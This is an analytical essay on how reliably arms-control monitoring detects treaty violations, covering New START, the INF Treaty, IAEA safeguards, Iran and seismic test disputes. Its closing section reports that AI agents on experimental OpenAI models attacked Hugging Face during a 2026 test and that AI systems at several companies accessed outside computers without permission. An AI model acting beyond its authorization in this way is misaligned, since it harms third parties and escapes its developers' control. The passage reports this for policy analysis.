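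The value of r also depends on the kind of violation. A secret with a 10 per cent chance of coming out each year has a 19 per cent chance of doing so within two years, against 65 per cent within ten. Large programmes also employ more people who might defect. The known cases therefore probably over-represent long and large programmes. They also under-represent recent violations, since four of the six took more than ten years to come out. A low count for the past decade might therefore look very different in 2040.

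Researchers who count wild animals face a similar problem, and they sometimes solve it by comparing two independent counts. Suppose defectors exposed six secret programmes and satellites found four, with three programmes on both lists. The satellites found half of the programmes the defectors exposed. If they also found half of all programmes, there were eight. The two sources together found seven, which leaves one hidden.

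Estimating the number of secret weapons programmes from the overlap between satellite and defector reports would probably produce an undercount. A small programme in ordinary buildings is hard for both sources to find, and intelligence agencies point their satellites at places that defectors have described. Both effects increase the overlap and make the search seem more complete than it was.

Baker counts seven states as having pursued nuclear weapons while in the NPT. Inspectors seem to have produced the first clear evidence in only one, North Korea. In the others, the first evidence came from war, foreign intelligence, exiles or the governments themselves. This gives a rough estimate that inspectors were the first to expose 14 per cent of secret programmes, though with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from below 1 per cent to 58 per cent. Any programmes that remain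 undiscovered would lower the true share.

If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion at declared sites, a clean record across 40 states implies that at most about 8 per cent of them attempted one. If the chance of detecting a secret programme were 14 per cent, a clean record in the same 40 states would be compatible with secret programmes in about half of them. Hardly anyone believes that the real share is so high, but that confidence rests on foreign intelligence and the judgement that most of these states do not want nuclear weapons, rather than on the inspection record.

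## What states did when monitoring or their interests changed

Changes in monitoring or in a state's interests can help to tell deterrence, mutual restraint and weak detection apart.

| What changes | What happens next | Explanation that gains support |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring weakens | Conduct stays the same | Mutual restraint |
| Monitoring weakens | Serious violations increase | Deterrence |
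| Monitoring improves | Old violations come to light | Weak detection |
| A party's interests change | It breaks or leaves the agreement | Mutual restraint, as the reason for its earlier compliance |

No real case is as clear-cut as the table. Monitoring and interests often change together, and when analysts lose monitoring, they also lose some of the evidence of what states do next.

### New START after inspections stopped

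New START comes closest to a test of weaker monitoring. In March 2020 Russia declared 1,326 deployed long-range warheads and the United States 1,373, both well below the limit of 1,550 (Russia Matters, *Latest New START Numbers Show US, Russia Remain in Compliance*, 2020). The two governments then agreed to suspend inspections because of COVID-19 (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*).

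Russia refused to let inspectors return in August 2022. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, the government said that Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft carrying inspectors and made visas and payments difficult, so in practice only the United States could have inspected. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its numerical limits. Russia stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States responded by withholding its own. The two sides still notified each other of missile launches and major exercises.

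Russia's declared warhead total rose while no inspector could check it, reaching 1,474 in March 2022, according to UPI (2023), and 1,549 that September, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. The increase alone does not indicate cheating, because large swings were normal. The total had fallen by 100 in the six months before March 2020, probably because Russia was retiring old missiles. But a total of 1,549 suggests that the limit was constraining the number of warheads. Russia was much further below the limit on launchers, with 526 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2022 against the 700 allowed.

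American assessments became more cautious as the information ran out. The State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022. It thought Russia was likely below the limit at the end of that year and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By July 2023 the department still saw no significant activity above the limits. But it warned that its confidence would "diminish over time" if Russia kept ignoring the verification rules, Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* reported.

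The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. It also says Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

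Satellites can count silos and submarines but cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. Under the treaty, the host declared the number on every missile at a base, and inspectors picked one missile to check, up to ten times a year. Suppose Russia had 450 missiles and secretly put extra warheads on 45 of them. Ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of exposing at least one false declaration. If only ten missiles carried extra warheads, the chance would be 20 per cent. Inspections therefore made a large excess risky but were unlikely to catch a small one within a year. The State Department accepts that restored inspections would have left some doubt about the exact number of warheads in 2024.

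Some politicians described this record much more harshly. In a January 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) and a colleague accused Russia of violating the treaty "repeatedly and blatantly". President Trump used the words "grossly violated", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*. The charge is fair for the verification rules. The State Department lists five breaches in 2024, when Russia refused to allow inspections, attend meetings of the treaty's commission, send notifications, update its data or discuss sharing data from missile tests. Russia committed all five openly, and none was for deploying too many warheads.

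If fear of inspectors had been the main reason Russia stayed within the limit, a large increase should have been more likely after 2020. None appeared by the end of 2024, which favours mutual restraint as the explanation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspections, though, because satellite monitoring continued and could still deter Russia from building extra launchers. Until 2023, Russian planners also had reason to expect that inspectors might return and find whatever they had done in the meantime. New missiles and submarines take years to build, although a state can load stored warheads onto existing missiles much sooner. The war in Ukraine also changed Russia's interests and budget during the same period.

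The absence of a large increase is only weak evidence that Russia did not want one. Suppose that the chance of seeing no large increase was 95 per cent if Russia did not want one, and 60 per cent if inspections had been holding it back. The evidence then favours the first explanation by about 1.6 to 1, and an analyst who began with even odds would now give it a probability of 61 per cent. These figures are guesses, but the evidence would be much stronger only if a large increase had been nearly certain without inspections. The result is also almost no evidence against a small excess, which analysts could easily have missed.

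### After New START expired

The treaty's limits and monitoring both ended when it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the expiry, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did, CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* reported. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that negotiators had also discussed future arms control in Abu Dhabi, but found it "hard to imagine" an informal extension, according to PBS.

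American officials spoke more openly about expansion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that the United States could deploy weapons it held in reserve if the president ordered it. The US Air Force said it was ready to add warheads to its Minuteman III missiles, according to Коммерсантъ's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*, a Russian report of an American article. The United States has 400 of these missiles with one warhead each, so adding a second to each would deploy 400 more.

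Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. If this single report is right, the United States began to expand within days of being free to do so. American compliance would then have owed more to the treaty's limits than to a lack of interest in more weapons. It would still be unclear whether officials had kept to those limits out of respect for the law or to avoid a Russian response.

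Outsiders may not see such changes. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis expected American submarines to leave port with more warheads and thought that Russia would not know. The two sides also no longer have agreed definitions of what counts as a deployed weapon. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load stored warheads.

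The United States and Russia also have new reasons to want more weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) cites an American estimate that China may have over 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. It also reports that some Russian officials have suggested new American missile defences could affect Russia's willingness to keep to the limits.

In August Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov was still complaining that Washington was keeping itself free to exceed the old limits at any moment, according to Интерфакс's *РФ сохраняет открытость для поиска политико-дипломатических путей стабилизации*. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)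 reported. Ryabkov said the next day that there were no grounds to expect arms control dialogue to resume, according to РИА Новости's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

Exceeding 1,550 warheads would now break a political promise at most, so it would not be recorded as a treaty violation. Anyone who uses this period to test the explanations therefore has to count warheads rather than violations.

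### The Russian missile and the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. The ban on missiles continued, and each side monitored it with national technical means. Russia later built a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8.

Christopher Ford, then the senior State Department official for arms control, gives the official American timeline in his review *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). By 2004 at the latest, Russia was open about wanting to end or change the treaty. It probably began developing the missile in secret by the middle of that decade, and it started flight tests in 2008. The United States raised the matter privately with Russia in May 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014.

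The six years between the first tests and the public charge include two delays. Detection and analysis took at most about five years, up to the private complaint, and public reporting took roughly another year. Detection may have taken much less time, because analysts could have recognised the missile well before diplomats mentioned it to Russia. The American compliance reports for 2010 to 2013 do not settle the question. They state that no INF issues were "raised" in the period, which describes diplomacy and leaves open what the intelligence agencies suspected. An outsider who counted published violations would have found none during the first six years of illegal testing.

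Russia's method of testing probably explains some of the delay. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had fired the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal on its own, so analysts had to establish that both involved the same missile. The old inspections might not have helped much, since they covered declared sites, and the American monitors at Votkinsk were looking for ballistic missiles.

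By the time Russia tested the missile, inspections had ended and its interests had changed, so either deterrence or mutual restraint could explain its earlier compliance. The timing slightly favours a change in interests, because the known development began several years after the last inspection but soon after Russia became dissatisfied with the treaty.

The case is better evidence of a weak response than of weak detection. After the United States accused it of a violation, Russia denied the charge and went on to finish the missile, manufacture it and deploy several battalions. Monitoring therefore came close to the standard Nitze had described to the Senate, which was to discover a significant violation early enough to respond. The United States declared a material breach in 2018 and left the treaty in 2019, by which time Russia had the missiles.

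### Whether Russia complies only when relations are good

Ford uses American compliance reports from 1984 to 2020 to argue more broadly that Moscow disregards some of its obligations when it sees the United States as an adversary, which is when arms control matters most. The reports from the mid-1980s describe Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and SALT II. As the Cold War ended, the Soviet government admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal and began dismantling it. Relations worsened again in the 2000s, and the list of violations grew. Apart from the missile, Ford cites Russia's suspension of a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, exercises by as many as 100,000 troops without proper notice, and the use of a nerve agent in Britain in 2018.

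If Ford is right, a low violation rate in a friendly period is a poor predictor of the rate in a hostile one. His argument supports the view that states comply when it serves their interests, although he recommends stronger verification and enforcement.

Ford acknowledges that Russia's record on long-range nuclear weapons does not fit the pattern. American reports up to 2020 consistently found Russia in compliance with New START, although relations had been hostile since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia was breaking the INF Treaty during the same years, so hostility cannot explain why it complied with one treaty and not the other.

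Monitoring might explain why Russia violated the INF Treaty while complying with New START, because New START had inspections and the INF Treaty no longer did. The comparison is useful evidence for deterrence, since Russia's government and its relations with Washington were the same in both cases. But Russia's interests differed, because the INF Treaty banned an entire class of missile that it wanted, whereas New START let it keep a large force and choose its composition. The comparison probably supports deterrence about as strongly as Russia's conduct after 2020 counts against it.

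Another problem is that Ford's evidence consists of accusations by the United States government, whose officials may be readier to accuse Russia when relations are bad. The number of published violations would then vary with relations even if Russian conduct did not change. In its 2005 report, the government judged that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons programme. In its 2010 report, it found no indication that Russia's current research had a forbidden purpose, and said it was unclear whether Russia had met its obligations. On chemical weapons, it found a violation in 2005 but in 2010 could not tell whether Russia's declaration was complete. New evidence may explain these changes, but the Obama administration, which issued the 2010 report, was also trying to improve relations with Moscow.

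The worst known Soviet violation also fits Ford's pattern poorly. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme during the détente of the 1970s and kept it running while relations improved in the late 1980s. Ford's series begins in 1984, so it does not cover the first period. Good relations did not prevent Moscow from cheating where nobody could inspect, although its behaviour may well respond to hostility.

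### What wider access revealed about nuclear activity

IAEA safeguards provide a test of the opposite case, in which monitoring increased. The Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider access and requires states to report more activities, including uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can compare these reports with satellite images and trade records. They can usually visit a location at 24 hours' notice, or in some cases at two hours' notice if they are already on a nuclear site.

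If many states had been hiding serious violations, this access should have exposed some of them. The best-known result came from South Korea, where the protocol took effect in February 2004. That August the government told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. It also disclosed that they had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The laser experiments produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Even if all of it had been uranium-235, that would be 1/125,000 of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg.

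Standard safeguards missed violations in South Korea, some for more than twenty years, but the violations were far too small to produce a weapon. The protocol has not exposed a hidden bomb programme in any state that had fully accepted it. This is evidence against large secret programmes being common in those states, but it is much weaker evidence about other states, because governments with something to hide can refuse the protocol. North Korea and Syria under Assad never brought it into force, and Libya accepted it only after renouncing its weapons programme.

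The IAEA has also not finished assessing many of the states that accepted the protocol. Once it has evaluated a state under the protocol and found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For 2021, it had not reached this conclusion for 60 of the 132 states with both standard safeguards and the protocol in force. The evaluation takes years and some states had joined recently, so an unfinished assessment does not imply a violation, but it also provides no evidence of compliance at undeclared sites.

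That leaves 72 states with a favourable conclusion. If the IAEA had a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret programme, up to 14 per cent of such states could have one under the rule of three. With a 90 per cent chance, the limit would be just under 5 per cent. Nobody has measured the real chance of detection, so the result is only modest evidence of mutual restraint among these states.

### Iran's changing access

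The IAEA's access in Iran has widened and narrowed several times. An exile group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from late 2003 to early 2006. It did so again from January 2016 under a nuclear deal with six world powers, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The deal also let the IAEA monitor the workshops where Iran made centrifuges.

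The wider access exposed old violations, as we would expect if earlier detection had been weak. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three undeclared locations and found particles of processed uranium. The IAEA concluded in May 2025 that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The protocol let inspectors demand access, but they knew where to look partly because Israel had stolen Iran's nuclear archive in 2018.

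Iran's compliance with the limits on enrichment is a better test of deterrence. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits, announcing its steps as it took them, while inspectors still had full access. By January 2021 it was enriching uranium to 20 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. It did not stop applying the protocol or cut back the additional monitoring until February 2021. It began enriching to 60 per cent that April, again openly.

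Fear of discovery therefore cannot have kept Iran within the limits. The case is strong evidence that Iran complied only as long as it received something in return. Supporters of deterrence can reply that the United States had already imposed the main penalty, so Iran had less to lose from a breach. On that view, penalties still matter, but good monitoring could not hold Iran to the deal without the threat of punishment.

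The reduced monitoring also made later compliance harder to judge. In June 2022 Iran had 27 IAEA cameras removed, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Until June 2025, inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the growing stock of uranium. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed the main enrichment sites on 22 June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

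The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but by November 2025 they had not checked this stock or visited the bombed plants. Iran then abandoned a September agreement on restoring inspections. While inspectors cannot reach the material, the lack of recorded diversion is not evidence that Iran has left it in place.

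## What minor and technical violations reveal

Verifiers have found many small breaches and few large ones. Their success in detecting small breaches, such as a late notification, may be evidence that they would also detect a hidden missile force, but that depends on why the small breaches were recorded.

A report of a minor violation may mean that the monitoring is sensitive enough to pick up even trivial breaches. The accused party may have made an honest mistake or read an ambiguous text in its own way, which Chayes and Chayes consider the usual explanation. It may also be testing how the other side responds before trying something larger. The accusing government may be complaining for political effect, for example to gain leverage in talks or to justify leaving the treaty.

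| Reading | Expected pattern | Expected timing | Expected correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitoring | Small breaches by most parties, including those with nothing to gain | Rises and falls with the amount of inspection | Varies with the violator's motive |
| Honest error or ambiguous text | Mistakes in both directions, often over vague or new rules | Mostly early in a treaty or after new equipment arrives | Quick, through an explanation or clearer text |
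| Testing the response | Breaches that favour the violator and grow if nobody objects | Follows a weak response to an earlier breach | Slow or partial, and only under pressure |
| Political complaint | More accusations without a matching change in conduct | Follows talks, elections or plans to leave a treaty | The accuser may persist after a correction, or lose interest without one |

More than one reading of the same case can be right. For example, a government can use very good satellites to detect an accidental breach and then publicise it to embarrass a rival.

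### Complaints settled in private

The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with many early complaints about the 1972 US-Soviet agreements. Podvig and Woolf attribute many of them to unclear treaty language. In 1973, the United States asked about new Soviet silos that looked as if they might hold extra missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were launch-control posts, and the United States closed the matter in 1977 after reviewing its own intelligence. In 1976, the Soviet Union admitted it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers, and it finished the work within months. The Soviet Union also complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites during construction, and the United States later made the shelters smaller.

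These cases fit honest error or ambiguous text better than testing, because both sides changed or explained their conduct and nothing larger followed. They also show that satellites could detect fairly small changes at missile fields, but this lesson did not extend to other weapons. *Great strategic debate*, an early-1980s article on treaty compliance, drew on disputes over SALT I, nuclear test yields and the Biological Weapons Convention to argue that nobody had gained a significant advantage by cheating, although the Soviet Union was running its secret biological weapons programme at the time.

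Private settlement can also keep a major change out of the record. START I barred parties from increasing the number of warheads on an existing type of missile, and a new type had to differ substantially from the old one. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The two missiles were essentially identical, so the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container to let inspectors tell them apart. According to Podvig and Woolf, this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of additional warheads. The case was larger than most recorded violations, but it was not counted because the United States chose not to raise it as a compliance concern.

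### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. A radar in the interior could track missiles overhead and guide interceptors for a nationwide defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the Soviet Union chose the location for convenience, which apparently mattered more than complying with the treaty.

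The radar clearly breached the treaty, but its military value was doubtful. Soviet officials claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site and found that the radar's location and direction conflicted with the treaty. They largely agreed that it would be unsuitable for directing a missile defence. They also doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites, a point Soviet representatives conceded in the Standing Consultative Commission.

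The American complaint was accurate and politically useful. The United States raised it in the commission in 1983, the year President Reagan announced a plan for a nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty did not permit. Podvig and Woolf say the accusation helped his administration answer opponents of the plan. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about new American radars in Greenland and England, and Podvig and Woolf think it had some technical merit. The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich stresses in a UNIDIR commentary, *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* (2020), that this complaint never became as prominent. Counting only the well-known accusations would give one illegal radar, although there may have been three.

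Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, six years after the first complaint. The United States had rejected a freeze on construction and warned that the dispute could prevent ratification of START. Stefanovich adds that Soviet leaders wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. Because Moscow corrected the violation slowly and under pressure, it does not look like an honest error. It could have been a test of the U.S. response, but no larger violation of the treaty followed.

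Here, the detection of a small breach is fairly strong evidence that a large one would have been detected too. A nationwide defence would have needed several large radars as well as interceptors, and the same satellites would have watched for all of them. If the satellites had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting each of five radars, independently of the others, they would have about a 3 per cent chance of missing all five.

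### Nuclear tests and disputed seismic readings

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limits underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding this limit. Its evidence came from distant seismic stations, which measure the strength of a shock wave and not the yield of the explosion. To convert one into the other, seismologists use a relation of the form

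m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a depends on the rock. American analysts knew the relation mainly from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs more of the wave than the older, colder rock under the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a larger reading in Kazakhstan, and analysts disagreed about how much to correct for this.

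Suppose b is 0.8 and the true value of a in Kazakhstan is 0.3 higher than analysts assume. They will overestimate every yield there by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4, so a legal 100-kiloton test will look like a 237-kiloton one. Because the same error affects every test at the site, ten apparent violations would be barely stronger evidence than one.

Random errors can also produce false alarms. Suppose the formula is right on average, 95 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, and a state conducts 20 tests of 120 kilotons each. About five would appear to exceed 150 kilotons. A compliant state that tests just below a limit will therefore appear to violate it repeatedly.

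In 1988 each government let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site with instruments placed close by. The measurements gave seismologists better information for calibrating their estimates, and many independent experts thought the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with a protocol that provided for notification and verification of tests. The dispute is weak evidence that monitors could detect small excesses, because the recorded excesses may not have happened.

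Seismic evidence still causes disputes. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that an American official, citing a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, called the event a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75. China denied the charge and called it a pretext for resuming American tests.

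Outside experts could not determine whether China had conducted a nuclear test. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the international test-ban network recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tons of explosive power that the network can reliably detect, so its head said that this data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found a signal that could be consistent with an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look similar when the evidence comes from one good station.

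The United States says China muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. According to an American National Academies study that Liang cites, a cavity in rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A test of 300 tons would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The network's success in detecting North Korea's declared tests is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a muffled one.

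### South Korea's experiments

South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments involved so little material that their discovery might seem to show that safeguards are highly sensitive. Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium* reports that ten laser experiments produced uranium with an average enrichment of about 10 per cent. The total of 200 milligrams therefore contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the IAEA's significant quantity. The highest enrichment was 77 per cent, close to the 80 to 90 per cent that bombs usually require. South Korean scientists had earlier separated less than a gram of plutonium. Nuclear Engineering International's *South Korea violated NPT over AVLIS research* mentions inspections of facilities where they had converted uranium in the 1980s.

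But inspectors learned of the enrichment only when the government disclosed it in connection with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, according to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). South Korea said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that their institute did not tell the responsible ministry until late June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount.

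The case shows that a cooperative government may disclose a small, old violation when the rules change, but not that inspectors would find a large programme whose leaders are determined to keep it secret.

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called South Korea's failure to report its experiments a matter of serious concern. The Board of Governors agreed in November 2004, but noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It did not formally find South Korea in noncompliance or refer the case to the Security Council.

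Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) criticizes the IAEA for continuing to investigate Iran over breaches similar to South Korea's, although only South Korea had enriched uranium to a level that suggested an interest in weapons. The comparison gives too little weight to scale, because Iran had been secretly building an industrial enrichment plant. But it shows that two states can break the same reporting rules and receive different entries in the compliance record.

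### The dispute over converted American launchers

New START limited each side to 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and heavy bombers. A state could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer carry out its nuclear role. The United States converted 56 submarine launchers for Trident II missiles and 41 B-52H bombers, but Russia rejected their removal from the count.

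*The New START Treaty*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives Moscow's figure of 101 US launchers and bombers above the limit. The submarine launchers and bombers account for 97 of these, and Russian officials have attributed the other four to silos that the United States classified as training launchers. In September 2022 the United States declared exactly 800, the treaty limit, so by Russia's count it had 901, almost 13 per cent too many.

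More sensitive monitoring could not have resolved this dispute, because both governments knew which launchers and bombers were involved and disagreed about whether they had been converted thoroughly enough. This fits the view that such disputes come from ambiguous treaty text, though the complaint was also politically useful to Russia, which cited American violations when it suspended its participation in 2023.

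The U.S. Department of State insists that the United States fully complied with the treaty's central limits. In its 2025 compliance report, the department says it has reviewed legitimate foreign complaints "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". Outsiders should give this self-assessment limited weight, as they should Russia's claim.

Semafor reported that the US Navy began putting more missiles on some submarines in February 2026. If that is true, at least some of the conversions may have been easy to reverse. That would make Russia's concern more reasonable, but it would not prove a violation, because the treaty may have allowed such conversions.

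### Two separate chances of detection

A small breach found at a declared site is mainly evidence about how well monitoring works at declared sites. Suppose inspectors detect 95 per cent of violations at declared sites and 10 per cent at undeclared sites. If a state commits 20 minor violations at declared sites and two serious ones at undeclared sites, inspectors find on average 19 of the minor violations and 0.2 of the serious ones. There is an 81 per cent chance (0.9²) that they miss both serious violations.

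An analyst who ignored the difference between the sites would calculate an average detection rate of 87 per cent, or 19.2 out of 22, and would therefore put the chance of missing both serious violations at under 2 per cent. Finding more minor violations would not correct this mistake. Finding 19 of 20 minor violations at declared sites is equally likely whether the detection rate at undeclared sites is 10 or 60 per cent, so it gives the analyst no reason to prefer either figure.

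The inference is much stronger when a serious violation has to involve a declared site. If a secret plant needed material from a declared store, the state could be caught at either place, and the combined chance of detection would be 95.5 per cent (1 − 0.05 × 0.9). A state with its own secret supply of uranium would avoid the larger risk, which is detection at the declared store. This is why even small accounting discrepancies can matter. North Korea's false plutonium declaration in 1992, for example, pointed to activity that inspectors had not seen.

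### How American reports count violations

The latest available US compliance report, dated April 2025, covers events in 2024. Its terms distinguish binding obligations from political ones, and firm findings from suspicions.

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The United States has determined that a state broke a binding agreement | North Korea's biological weapons programme |
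| Non-adherence | A state failed to keep a political commitment | Uzbekistan's missing military data |
| Compliance or adherence concern | There is reason to suspect a breach, but the facts or the law are uncertain | Chinese research on toxins with possible weapons uses |
| No finding of violation, with concern remaining | The evidence does not support a finding, but questions remain | Burma's past nuclear work |

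A simple count of findings would be misleading. The report accuses two countries, Russia and North Korea, of having offensive biological weapons programmes. It accuses four, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Uzbekistan, of failing to keep their commitments under the Vienna Document, under which European and Central Asian states are meant to share information about their armed forces. Uzbekistan has not sent its annual data since 2003. Kyrgyzstan last sent data in 2014 and is not connected to the network that states use to exchange it. The State Department has offered both countries practical help, which suggests that it attributes their failures partly to a lack of capacity. Russia, by contrast, announced in a letter that it would not provide its data.

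The public version also does not include even all the violations that American officials believe they have found. The State Department warns that some findings and concerns may appear only in SECRET or TOP SECRET annexes. In an earlier edition, it said it had made some findings of violations only in the most highly classified version (U.S. State Department, 2019).

Changes in coverage can also alter the number, even if no country behaves differently. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the 2019 report added profiles of several countries under the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas the previous edition had covered only Russia. After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over military sites, the State Department said it would stop covering compliance with the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges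 Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

The timing of accusations may also reflect politics. The Washington Times (2020) reported that an American envoy publicised nine alleged Russian compliance failures in June 2020, just before arms talks. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised that year's State Department report for offering little evidence while the Trump administration was leaving arms control agreements. An accusation made at a suspicious time can still be true, as the Krasnoyarsk case shows, but such timing makes the number of accusations a poor measure of how often countries cheat.

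The American accusation that China carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020 illustrates how much the reporting step can matter. In 2019 the United States said that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but stopped short of finding a violation. The public report of April 2025, nearly five years after the alleged explosion, mentioned no new issue about nuclear testing. The accusation came in February 2026, one day after New START expired and about three months after President Trump had called for new American tests. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood 2026) quotes a former official as saying that the information had been declassified. Disclosure changed the probability of reporting in the product formula for recorded violations, but not the attempt rate or the probability of detection for 2020.

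### When a run of minor violations is reassuring

Minor violations are most reassuring when inspectors find them without help, especially if the violator has tried to hide them. In 2022, for example, IAEA inspectors checked natural uranium left over from undeclared Iranian experiments in 1995–2000 and found that the amount did not match Iran's declaration. The agency later put the discrepancy at about 30 kg, a small fraction of the 10 tonnes of natural uranium that it treats as a significant quantity. Inspectors were able to detect it more than 20 years after the experiments, but only once they had access to the material.

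The direction of errors is also informative, because honest mistakes should sometimes harm the party that makes them. If a state is equally likely to overstate or understate its forces by accident, the chance that ten independent mistakes all understate them is about one in a thousand. Such a run would suggest deliberate cheating or a biased method of counting, so inspectors should examine how the state prepares its figures before accusing it. Errors that stop after an explanation are less worrying than those that return in a new form or grow after a weak response.

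A fall in recorded violations can be a bad sign if inspectors have also lost access. Late notices, refused visits and missing data deserve more attention than an equally small excess of weapons, because they make other violations harder to find. A state can also limit inspectors' access without committing a violation. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors. Its safeguards agreement allowed this, but the agency's director general said it harmed the IAEA's ability to conduct inspections.

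## What the compliance record of AI developers shows so far

AI developers have a much shorter compliance record than states. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026, and the European Union gained the power to enforce its own rules for such models that August. By early December, neither California nor the EU had announced a fine or a finding of violation under these laws. That year, AI systems at several companies accessed computers outside those companies without permission.

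Public debate often conflates three events: a developer breaking a law, a developer breaking a voluntary commitment, and a model doing something nobody authorized. Laws and commitments bind the developer, not the model, so a model's unauthorized act is not in itself a compliance violation. It may reveal one, for example if the developer promised a safeguard and left it out.

During a test in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledges the attack, so nobody disputes that its models acted without authorization. California has asked a court to find that OpenAI also misled the public and broke state law, but the court has not yet ruled.

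### Which rules are binding

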